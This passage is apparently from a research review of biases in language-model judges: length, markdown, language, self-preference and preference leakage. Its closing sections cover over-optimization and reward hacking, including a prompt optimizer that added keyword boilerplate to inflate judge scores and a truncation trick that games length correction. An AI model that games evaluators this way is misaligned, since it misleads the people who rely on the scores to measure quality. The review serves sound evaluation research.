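$$P(m \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi \tanh\frac{\Delta L}{\text{sd}(\Delta L)}}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

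The model term measures how much better m is than b overall. In the length term, ΔL is the difference in length between the two answers, sd(ΔL) is its standard deviation, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts. The tanh function levels off, so the first extra paragraph counts for more than the fifth. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the reference model than others.

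The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate the difficulty γ_x of each instruction once, from the verdicts on all models on the leaderboard.
2. For each model separately, find the remaining coefficients that best fit the judge's verdicts on its 805 answers.
3. Set the length term to zero, compute the predicted probability of a win on each instruction, and average.

Suppose the model term is −0.4, φ is 0.8 and the instruction term is 0. If the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference, the length term is 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61. The total is then 0.21, which gives a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, the total is −0.4, which gives a 40% chance. The corrected figure still behaves like a win rate, and the reference model still scores exactly 50% against itself.

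To test the correction, Dubois and colleagues told models either to be as concise as possible while giving all necessary information, or to answer with as much detail as possible. The table shows win rates in percent.

| Model | Raw: wordy | Raw: standard | Raw: brief | Corrected: wordy | Corrected: standard | Corrected: brief |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 64.3 | 50.0 | 22.9 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 41.9 |
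| Mixtral 8x7B | 24.6 | 18.3 | 13.7 | 23.2 | 23.7 | 23.0 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 23.2 | 15.8 | 9.4 | 33.8 | 30.2 | 21.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 24.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 30.3 | 25.3 | 18.2 |

Before the correction, one sentence in the prompt could change GPT-4 Turbo's score by 41 points, but afterwards the range was about 10 points. Dubois and colleagues report that the average variation across the three prompts, relative to each model's score, fell from 25% to 10%. In points, the improvement was small for some models, such as the June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose range only shrank from 13.8 to 12.2.

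The correction also changed the leaderboard's order. A fine-tuned version of the small open model Mistral, with a scoring model choosing the best of 16 answers, had a raw win rate of 34.9%. GPT-4, whose answers were about half as long, had 23.6%. After the correction, GPT-4 had 38.1% and the Mistral model 30.0%. The leaderboard's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though with 38 models this gain could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

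A correction like this can also be gamed. Someone could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters and leave only the clear winners at full length. The regression would then attribute the losses to length and predict that the model would win at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected rate was 25.9%. Penalizing large values of φ lowered the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

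### When the correction removes real quality

Length-controlled win rates assume that length can be separated from quality. This is doubtful when a model is told to be brief, because leaving things out may make its answers worse. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared ordinary and length-controlled win rates with human votes on GPT-4's answers under three different prompts.

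| Prompt asks for | Human votes | Judge, raw | Judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise answers | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Detailed answers | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Higher quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

In all three cases, the raw rate was closer to the human votes than the length-controlled rate was. For concise answers, the length-controlled rate was more than three times the human rate. For the prompt that asked for higher quality, the length-controlled rate showed no advantage, although the human votes showed a clear one.

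The two tests compare different things, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the better match to Chatbot Arena. The Arena test compares many models, some of which were probably tuned to write the long answers that judges like. The other test compares several versions of one model, and the longer answers may contain more of what people want. Human votes are also an imperfect standard, since people may overvalue length too. The corrected rate is more useful for comparing models whose usual answers differ in length, but a team that wants to know whether users will prefer a new prompt would benefit from looking at the raw rate as well.

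An alternative that needs no regression is to compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length, though this requires reference answers of several lengths. In the same paper, the judge's win rates with this method were within about one point of human win rates.

### Two studies of the same judges

Two papers from 2026 seem to disagree about whether length still matters. Norman and colleagues found that on MT-Bench, the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length between two answers was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. They recommend that teams using standard pairwise prompts stop treating length bias as a main concern, but caution that they tested only one prompt. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, compared nine ways of reducing bias and found that some judges strongly preferred expanded answers.

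The choice of judges can't explain the difference, because Norman and colleagues tested all five of Soumik's judges. In the table, Soumik's scores are the share of pairs on which the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer minus the share on which it preferred the other one. If there are no ties, a score of +0.40 means the judge preferred the longer or formatted answer on 70% of pairs.

| Judge | Length correlation (Norman and colleagues) | Preference for the longer answer (Soumik) | Preference for markdown (Soumik) |
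|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.001 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.003 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.001 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.003 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.004 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Norman and colleagues used natural pairs, in which length and quality vary together. A judge could favor padding but penalize long, rambling mistakes, and the two effects would cancel out. So neither a high correlation nor one near zero proves whether a bias exists.

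The correlations are also suspiciously small. A value of 0.01 corresponds to choosing the longer answer about 50.5% of the time, whereas on AlpacaEval GPT-4 chose it 68% of the time and people 64%. Most of the 21 values are below 0.005, although chance would typically move the correlation on 2,391 pairs by 0.01 to 0.02 even if the judge ignored length. The order swap may explain this. If the calculation reversed the verdict after a swap but not the length difference, the two orders would cancel out, and even a judge that always chose the longer answer would get a correlation of zero. This is only a guess, but these figures are weak grounds for ignoring length.

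Soumik's test fits the definition of a bias more closely. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 50 pairs, each with a base answer and an expansion meant to elaborate without adding new facts. The base answers averaged 64 words and the expansions 178. In 16 pairs the expansion was shorter than the base answer, so Soumik scored each verdict by which answer was actually longer.

No person checked that the longer versions in the test were no better, and an explanation of 178 words may well help a reader more than one of 64. The samples of 50 pairs are also small, with a margin of error of up to about 0.28 either way. The preferences of Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are still clear, but Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers could be chance.

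That preference also depended on the prompt. When Soumik prompted the judges to reason step by step, Claude's score rose to +0.06 and GPT-4o's to +0.26. Perhaps a judge that lists the merits of each answer lists more for the longer one.

In a separate set of 25 pairs, Soumik cut long answers to about 40% of their length. The judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. A judge that simply favored length would do the same, so the result can't show that a judge is free of bias, but it does show that Claude and GPT-4o respond to missing content.

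### Markdown and plain prose

The largest effects in Soumik's study came from *markdown*, a notation that uses symbols such as asterisks and hash signs to mark bold text, lists and headings. The judges compared markdown and plain-prose versions of the same content in 50 pairs, each presented in both orders. Four of the five judges clearly preferred markdown.

Soumik calls this the dominant bias, far larger than position bias, which was at most 0.04. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the position test used two identical answers, which a judge can easily recognize as a tie. The judges of 2023 also declared ties on identical answers, but they had a strong position bias when the answers differed slightly.

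Whether the preference for markdown is a bias depends on whether formatting makes an answer better. To check, Soumik and a volunteer judged 30 of the pairs without knowing which position held the markdown version. They chose markdown 57% of the time, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time on the same pairs. The two people agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs, about the rate expected by chance, which suggests that most of the pairs were nearly equal for readers. But the human rate comes from only 60 votes by two people, one of them the study's author. Its margin of error is at least 13 points, so only the higher judge rates are clearly above it.

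The preference also varied by subject. On mathematics questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown every time, for a score of +1.00. On creative writing, they scored +0.25 and 0.00 respectively. Judges that had learned where headings and lists help readers would show roughly this pattern, but choosing markdown every time seems excessive when people are almost evenly split.

Step-by-step reasoning reduced the preference for markdown from +0.76 to +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from +0.68 to +0.49 for Claude. The combined strategy that most improved Claude's agreement with people on MT-Bench instead raised its preference for markdown to +0.73. Converting both answers to plain text before judging is a more direct solution, as long as formatting isn't part of the task.

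Style may also help explain why high scores from judges don't always reflect other improvements. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that judges' preferences did not correlate with concrete measures of alignment. Remeli and Hardt recovered accuracy rankings from pairwise verdicts, but they asked the judge which answer was correct, not which it preferred.

### Style control on leaderboards

Leaderboards based on human votes have a similar problem. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced *style control* for Chatbot Arena, which adds style terms to the Bradley-Terry model in much the same way as the length correction does for AlpacaEval. The terms cover answer length and the numbers of headings, bold passages and lists. For each feature, the regression uses the relative difference between the two answers:

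$$\frac{\text{feature}_A - \text{feature}_B}{\text{feature}_A + \text{feature}_B}$$

A 20-token gap therefore counts as a length difference of 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. LMSYS then normalized these values to make the features comparable.

Length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a typical difference in length, the longer answer wins about 56% of votes between two otherwise equal models. This advantage equals about 43 points on the Arena scale, nearly three times the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because answers with lists also tend to be longer.

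With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Arena voters therefore seem to respond mainly to length, whereas most of Soumik's judges responded more strongly to markdown. The two studies measured these effects too differently to compare exactly, but the contrast suggests that a judge can favor formatting more than the people it replaces.

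Style control has the same limitation as length control. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and notes, for example, that explaining the reasoning may make an answer both longer and better. In that case, the adjusted ranking would give the model too little credit.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) also uses style control, for a separate leaderboard based on human votes, and LMArena's later *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and a five-step scale from very negative to very positive sentiment to the controls. Each added feature makes it more debatable what counts as style. For example, a friendly tone is irrelevant in a proof but may be part of a good answer to someone who asks for comfort.

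### Language and fluency

Translation is well suited to testing for bias because it changes an answer's language but leaves its content largely the same. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used 11,478 exam questions in English and in 14 professional translations. Seven judges, prompted to ignore language, chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language.

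Zhou and colleagues measured the preference for English as the judge's accuracy when the English answer was correct minus its accuracy when the other answer was correct. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the English answer is correct and 70% of the time when the other answer is correct. Its preference for English is then 20 points. If the English answer is correct half the time, the judge picks it 60% of the time.

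Most judges favored English answers when the question was in English, but results varied widely when the question was in the other language. In that case, Aya-Expanse-32B, a multilingual model, still favored English in almost every language, while M-Prometheus-14B, which was trained as a multilingual judge, almost always favored the language of the question.

Judges' accuracy also varied by language when both answers were in the same language. It was highest in European languages, lower in Asian ones and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges were close to guessing. The gaps were smallest in mathematics and engineering and largest in subjects such as psychology, business and economics. Lower accuracy makes the verdicts less useful, but it isn't a bias in the sense used here because it favors neither answer.

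One possible cause of the preference for English is that judges like text that they find predictable. The usual measure of this is *perplexity*:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_i\right)$$

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer and p_i is the probability the model assigned to token i. If every token had a probability of 0.25, the perplexity would be 4. Fluent text in a familiar language usually has low perplexity.

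The judge M-Prometheus-14B tended to prefer the more predictable answer. The difference in log perplexity had a correlation of about −0.3 to −0.4 with the judge's preference, and so accounted for only 9% to 16% of the variation. When Zhou and colleagues added the answers' language to a regression that already included perplexity, the prediction improved most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. This may somewhat overstate the effect of language, because they had to rewrite the answers in the judge's own style before measuring perplexity, which added noise.

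Fluency therefore explains only part of the preference. A judge that can barely process Yoruba probably also picks the other answer because it can't check the Yoruba one. If so, telling it to ignore the language won't help much.

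## Preference for the judge's own writing

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to favor its own output more than the output's quality warrants. It is hard to prove because a strong model that picks its own answer may be right. If a judge wrote the better answer to 80 of 100 questions and picked its own answer on exactly those 80, it would look biased but have made no mistakes. A test therefore needs an independent estimate of quality, and studies of self-preference disagree partly because they estimate quality in different ways.

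In 2023, Zheng and colleagues compared the verdicts of model judges with human votes. GPT-4's win rate was 10 points higher when it was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was 25 points higher. But both judges also favored some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to determine whether the judges were biased toward their own writing. They added that a controlled test is difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style can easily change its quality.

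### Recognizing one's own text

One possible cause is that a judge recognizes its own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, using news summaries written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and people. They showed a model two summaries, one its own, and asked in separate queries which was better and which it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

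The researchers then gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 extra training on 500 articles to recognize their own summaries, and both became more than 90% accurate. The summaries stayed the same, but the better a model recognized its own, the more strongly it preferred them.

This is weaker evidence of a cause than it seems. Both questions showed two summaries and asked for a "1" or a "2", so a model trained to identify its own summary may have kept picking it when the question changed. As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels. These models fell on the same line, so the two measures move together even when the training has nothing to do with authorship. That doesn't show which one affects the other, and they call their results initial evidence.

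They also had no human ratings of quality. Their best sign of a real bias was that two models' preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%. For example, if GPT-4 prefers its own summary to GPT-3.5's in 70% of cases and GPT-3.5 prefers its own in 45%, there must be some articles on which each prefers its own. At least one of them is wrong about each of those articles, but we can't tell which from the sum.

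### Unearned credit and unrecognized merit

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define bias as the rate at which a judge votes for itself minus the rate at which its answer is really better, which they call Acc. This difference has two parts:

$$\text{bias} = (1-\text{Acc}) \times \text{unearned credit} - \text{Acc} \times \text{unrecognized merit}$$

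Unearned credit is how often the judge picks its own answer when that answer is worse, and unrecognized merit is how often it picks the other answer when its own is better.

Suppose a judge has the better answer on 60 of 100 questions. It votes for itself on 54 of those 60 and on 16 of the other 40. Its rate of unearned credit is 16/40, or 40%, and its rate of unrecognized merit is 6/60, or 10%. The bias is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.10, which matches the 10 extra votes it gives itself (70 votes for 60 better answers). If it had instead missed 16 of its 60 better answers, the two kinds of error would cancel and the bias would be zero despite 32 wrong verdicts. Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on unearned credit.

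A judge can give itself unearned credit without favoring its own writing. A judge that tossed a coin would pick its own answer half the time when that answer was worse. If its answer were better on 30 of 100 questions and worse on the other 70, its bias would be 0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.20, or 20 points. Real judges have a similar problem because they often judge poorly on the questions they answer wrongly.

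The control replaces the judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and keeps the correct rival answer. If the judge votes for the other model's wrong answer just as often, authorship did not affect its votes. The table shows some of the results as average voting probabilities. Open-ended tasks have no wrong answers, so for these the test used answers that other judge models rated worse.

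| Judge and task | Items | Votes for its own inferior answer | Votes for another model's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, exam questions | 58 | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 324 | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, exam questions | 50 | 62.0% | 42.7% | +19.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, exam questions | 145 | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, exam questions | 119 | 33.9% | 39.8% | −5.9 |
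| GPT-4, news summaries | 59 | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 |

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier papers' tests with this control on 37,448 pairs. On average, the judge's uncertainty accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only about half of the results remained statistically significant.

The share of self-preference that is real varies between judges, and a tenth is only the average. More than half of Gemma 2 9B's self-preference remained on AlpacaEval, while almost none of Llama 3.1 8B's remained on exam questions. The average also includes reductions of more than 100%, where the judge voted for other models' wrong answers more often than for its own, and these offset the large effects that remained for other judges.

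The effect remained most consistently in the Qwen 2.5 models, where it grew with model size. On exam questions, it rose from 2.8 points for the 3-billion-parameter version to 10.3 for the 7-billion version and 19.3 for the 72-billion version. Llama 3.3 70B still showed an effect on exam questions and code, and Gemma 2 9B on open-ended tasks. Roytburg and colleagues found similar, though noisier, results when they used only models of similar accuracy or only answers with the same mistake. This suggests that the effect isn't just due to a large model's wrong answers being more convincing than those of weaker models that fail the same questions.

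The matching is less convincing for the news summaries. The replacements for GPT-4's summaries came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. Two summaries can both lose to the same rival without being equally bad, so GPT-4 may have preferred the replacements because they were better. The negative result is therefore weak evidence that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

### Comparing answers of equal quality

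Another approach is to compare only answers that are about equally good. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 AlpacaEval questions. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which weren't among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points. For each judge, the researchers measured how often it picked its own answer in both presentation orders, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer when other models had written both. LongCat-Flash-Chat, the most biased judge, picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a self-preference of 30.7 percentage points.

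Eight of the 20 models favored themselves, nine favored other models, and three showed no clear preference. More capable models were not fairer. Of the 13 judges that could spot a clearly better answer at least 80% of the time, six favored themselves and four favored others, all by more than 8 points, and only three were close to neutral. A score near zero doesn't guarantee fairness, since Llama 3.2 3B got one by almost never picking the same answer in both orders.

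Yang and colleagues argue that subtracting the baseline removes general preferences, such as a preference for long answers. It does so only if the judge's own answers are typical. Suppose a judge prefers bulleted lists and always writes them, while only half of the other models do. It will pick its own answers more often than the baseline, even though it would treat any other model's lists the same way. A judge could also favor other models because its own answers have less of something it rewards, which may explain why Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored them by 22.9 points.

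Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average in four biased models when they compared the answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity. One of the four, LongCat-Flash-Chat, accounted for more than half of the reduction.

### Showing the same answer to different judges

A third approach keeps the answer the same and changes the judge. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing physicians. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being shown which model had written each one. If a model ranks its own answer second and the other seven judges rank it fifth on average, the model's self-preference is three places.

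All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. The average places in the table are calculated from the published win rates and rank differences.

| Model | Average place from its own judge | Average place from the other judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | 1.24 |
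| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | 0.32 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of the competing answers, but the other judges also considered it the best model. It ranked its answer 0.97 places higher than they did, which doesn't show that its self-preference is mild, because an answer that others already rank second can rise by only one place. GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of self-preference, since the other judges ranked its answers slightly below the middle.

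About an eighth of the average gap is a side effect of the method, because when the other judges rank their own answers higher, they push the other models' answers down. A typical model would have ranked its own answer about 1.07 places higher than a neutral judge would.

Whether a judge appears to favor its own writing also depends on the measure. GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers scores 0.75 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 5, than the other judges did, yet ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. Terra evidently grades strictly, and a test based only on scores would have suggested that it underrates its own writing.

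Hiding the models' names did not reduce self-preference. On a subset of 200 questions, it was 1.24 places with the names hidden and 1.15 with them shown. It was similar, at 1.26 places, when judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without a scoring rubric. In 200 simulated patient consultations, self-preference was smaller, at 0.53 to 0.62 places, but present at every conversation length.

These results show that judges rank their own answers higher than other judges do, but not that those rankings are wrong. No physicians had checked the rankings, and a model could be right about a medical point that the other seven missed. Comparing a judge's own answers only with human ones wouldn't show that it prefers its own writing, because it might favor AI writing in general. Ansari and colleagues cite a study in which medical judges favored AI answers over human ones, apparently because of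 their length and wording.

### Labels without a writing style

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed the models' own writing style by having ten models select sentences instead of writing them. Each model chose 20 elements for a story from the same list of 200 one-sentence elements, and did this 30 times. The models still had recognizable tastes, since a simple classifier could identify which one had made a selection 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

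When the models rated the selections without labels, Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher than the others on a 7-point scale. Nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After correcting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, Chae and colleagues found no self-preference on average. They had excluded two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. When those judges were included, the same analysis showed a self-preference of 0.18 points, but one that let the effect vary between judges showed no significant self-preference.

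Next, the researchers labeled each selection as either the judge's own or another language model's, sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised the score by 0.43 points on average, regardless of who had made the selection. The true author made no difference to the score, partly because the researchers had paired selections that the judge had already scored similarly. In a follow-up with research proposals rewritten in a uniform style, the label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered the feasibility score.

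### Which findings are compatible

Ansari and colleagues found that judges favored themselves slightly less when they saw the names. This seems to contradict the label results, but both findings can be right, because "your own selection" directly identifies the judge as the author, whereas a name like "GPT-5.6 Sol" does so only if the judge connects that name with itself. Names also carry reputations, which could help a rival.

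Ansari and colleagues' results also fit the finding that uncertainty explains most of the older measurements. An uncertain judge ranks partly at random, which moves answers toward the middle of the list. This could explain why Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers slightly above seventh place, but not why GPT-5.6 Sol moved its answers from the middle to near the top. The results also fit the finding that the effect grew with model size in the Qwen 2.5 family, since most of the medical judges are much stronger than the models in the older tests.

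The mixed results from Yang and colleagues are harder to compare because they measured whether a judge picks its own answers more often than other models' answers, not whether it rates its own answers higher than other judges do. If every judge, including the model itself, considers a model's answers too short, the model will seem to disfavor itself on the first measure and look neutral on the second.

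Judges still favored their own output in ordinary text with the names hidden, but not when there was no writing style to judge. The simplest explanation is that they reward features of their own writing, such as its structure or the kinds of evidence it cites, even if they don't recognize the author. Naming the author can add a separate bias.

### Judges that share a family or training data

If style causes judges to prefer their own writing, they should also favor models that write like them. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studies this using judges that never score their own text, and cites earlier evidence that judges favor functionally similar models.

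In the medical study, too, judges favored their own family's answers, ranking them 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes models judging themselves. But each family had two models, so the average would have been only about 0.6 if judges had no preference for answers from the other model in their family. The published averages imply a preference of roughly 1.2 places for that model's answers and 1.4 for a judge's own.

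Roytburg and colleagues found less sign of a family effect in older models. Excluding other models from the judge's family from the comparison barely changed the measured self-preference, which should have increased if the judges had favored those models' writing almost as much as their own.

Training data can also link a judge to a model it grades. Developers often train a small "student" model on answers written by a stronger "teacher" model. If the teacher or a related model later acts as the judge, it may favor the student's answers because they resemble the teacher's. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this *preference leakage*.

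GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, the teachers, each answered 30,000 prompts. Separate copies of two small models, the students, were then trained on each teacher's answers. Each test compared the students of two teachers, with each of those teachers as the judge. If a student wins 60% of comparisons when its own teacher judges and 40% when the other teacher does, its average is 50%. The 60% win rate is 20% higher than that average, so the student's leakage score is 20%. The table shows scores for students of GPT-4o and Gemini based on Mistral 7B, averaged over both students and two benchmarks.

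| How the judge is related to the model that wrote the training answers | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had learned from the judge's answers | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same series, for example GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family but an older series, for example GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

Leakage seems to weaken as the relationship becomes more distant, although the judges from the older series are also less capable, so their verdicts may have been noisier. When the teachers only chose between answers instead of writing them, the score fell to 5.2%.

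The evidence comes from only three teachers, and the score was large only when Gemini was one of the two being compared. It was close to zero between GPT-4o and Llama. The score also doesn't identify which judge is biased. If GPT-4o split its votes evenly between the two students and Gemini gave 75% of its votes to its own student, the score would be 27%, even though GPT-4o showed no favoritism.

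The judges mostly did no better than chance at recognizing their own students' answers, but a small classifier could tell the three teachers' students apart 82% of the time. When Li, Sun and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style, leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Part of the effect therefore seems to come from the teacher's style, which a judge can favor without recognizing its source.

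*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for judging and keeping it out of every system under test. This prevents a judge from grading its own answers, but the paper warns that overlapping training data may preserve some of the bias. A jury of models from several families has the same weakness if its members were trained on similar text. Since most developers don't disclose their training data, a team usually can't check whether a model under test was trained on the judge's output.

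## What happens when a system is trained or selected to please a judge

A judge's benchmark score is based on ordinary answers that nobody chose for their effect on the judge. When a developer selects answers by the judge's score, or trains a model to raise that score, far more of the answers are ones the judge overrates. *Over-optimization* means raising the score until it no longer tracks quality. This can happen without any intent to cheat if the developer simply keeps the highest-scoring answers.

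### Choosing the best of 16

Suppose a judge's score for an answer is

$$S = Q + 0.5L + E$$

Here Q is the answer's true quality, L is an irrelevant feature such as length, and E is random noise. The three are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and their variances are 1 for Q and L and 0.5 for E. This judge is fairly accurate on ordinary answers, picking the better of two random ones 77% of the time.

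Now a model writes 16 answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The expected effect follows in three steps:

1. The variance of the score is 1 + 0.5² + 0.5 = 1.75, so its standard deviation is 1.32.
2. The highest of 16 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 1.77 × 1.32 = 2.34 points above average.
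3. Each part of the score contributes to this gain in proportion to its variance. Quality contributes 1/1.75 = 57%, or 1.33 points. The feature contributes 14%, or 0.33 points, which means that L itself rises by 0.67. Noise contributes the remaining 0.67 points.

Selection achieves three quarters of the improvement that a perfect judge would have achieved. But the chosen answer also has more of the irrelevant feature, and its score overstates the improvement by one point.

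In this model, quality keeps rising with more selection, though slowly, because the shares stay the same however high the score goes. With 1,000 answers to choose from, quality rises by 2.45 points.

### When quality stops rising

The model assumes that L is harmless and that very large errors almost never happen. If either assumption fails, quality can fall while the score still rises.

Suppose an answer of length L loses L² points of quality for being too long or too short. The table shows the expected change compared with a single random answer.

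| Answers to choose from | Judge's score | Quality if length is harmless | Quality if extreme length does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | +2.34 | +1.33 | +0.99 |
| 150 | +3.50 | +2.00 | +1.12 |
| 1,000 | +4.29 | +2.45 | +1.07 |
| 1,000,000 | +6.43 | +3.68 | +0.43 |

In the last column, quality peaks at around 150 answers and then declines. Nothing in the judge's score marks that point.

Rare but huge errors have a similar effect. Suppose length is harmless again, but one answer in 1,000 contains something that adds 10 points to its score, whatever its quality. A set of 16 answers includes such an answer only 1.6% of the time, so the gain in quality barely changes. A set of 1,000 includes at least one 63% of the time, and such an answer almost always wins, so the expected gain in quality drops from 2.45 points to about 1. Statisticians call errors like these heavy-tailed. They are hard to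 find in advance, since a test on 350 ordinary answers would probably include none.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a judge's score into true quality, bias and noise. It defines *reward hacking* as training that raises the bias while true quality stays flat or falls.

### The 2022 scaling results

The standard measurements of over-optimization predate the use of chatbots as judges. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studied reward models, which are language models trained on comparisons to output a score. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters provided the labels instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models on 90,000 comparisons labeled by the large one. They then optimized answers against a small model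 and tracked how the large model scored them.

The large model's score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n selection, it followed the formula

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}$$

d measures how far selection moves the answers from what the model usually writes, α describes the early gain, and β describes how quickly errors reduce it. True quality peaks at d = α/(2β). Gao and colleagues chose this formula based on results with up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results with up to 60,000. The length example above has almost the same shape, because the highest score in a set also grows roughly in proportion to d.

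Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed noise alone can't explain the decline, for the reason given above. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike any in the small model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the model would keep rewarding length well past the point where length helps.

Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) extends these tests to 300,000 comparisons and 8,192 answers per prompt. In its fits, the best achievable gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each eightfold increase in data adds slightly less than the one before. It also finds that true scores often depart from a bell curve at the extremes,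 which is a reason to treat the model above as an illustration, not a forecast.

### From tuning a style to training a model

The mildest form of optimizing for a judge is when a developer tries several styles and submits the one that scores best on a leaderboard. Even with only a handful of candidates, this can raise the score, because averaging over hundreds of questions doesn't cancel out the judge's bias toward certain styles. That is why one sentence in the prompt could change GPT-4 Turbo's raw AlpacaEval win rate so much.

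Best-of-n selection is stronger because it picks a winner separately for each question. It helped a small Mistral model overtake GPT-4 in AlpacaEval's raw win rates, but it can only find answers that the model already sometimes writes.

Self-revision against a judge's feedback removes this limit, because each round starts from the result of the last one. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an optimizer that repeatedly rewrote a prompt to get higher scores from a judge. The judge graded written rationales and weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimizer changed the prompt so that every rationale opened with boilerplate full of those keywords, which raised the scores but added no meaning. The optimizer broke no rule in doing this, so a ban on cheating wouldn't have stopped it.

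Optimizing a judge's prompt against a small set of human labels is also a form of over-optimization. In the same paper, after adjustments on a subset of 15 directories, the judge matched human labels exactly on 80% of items in that subset, but on only 51.9% in the full suite of 54 repositories.

Reinforcement learning is usually the strongest pressure, because it changes the model itself and can turn a rare lucky error into a habit. Most recent experiments use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt. The strength of the push toward an answer is

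$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{sd}(r)}$$

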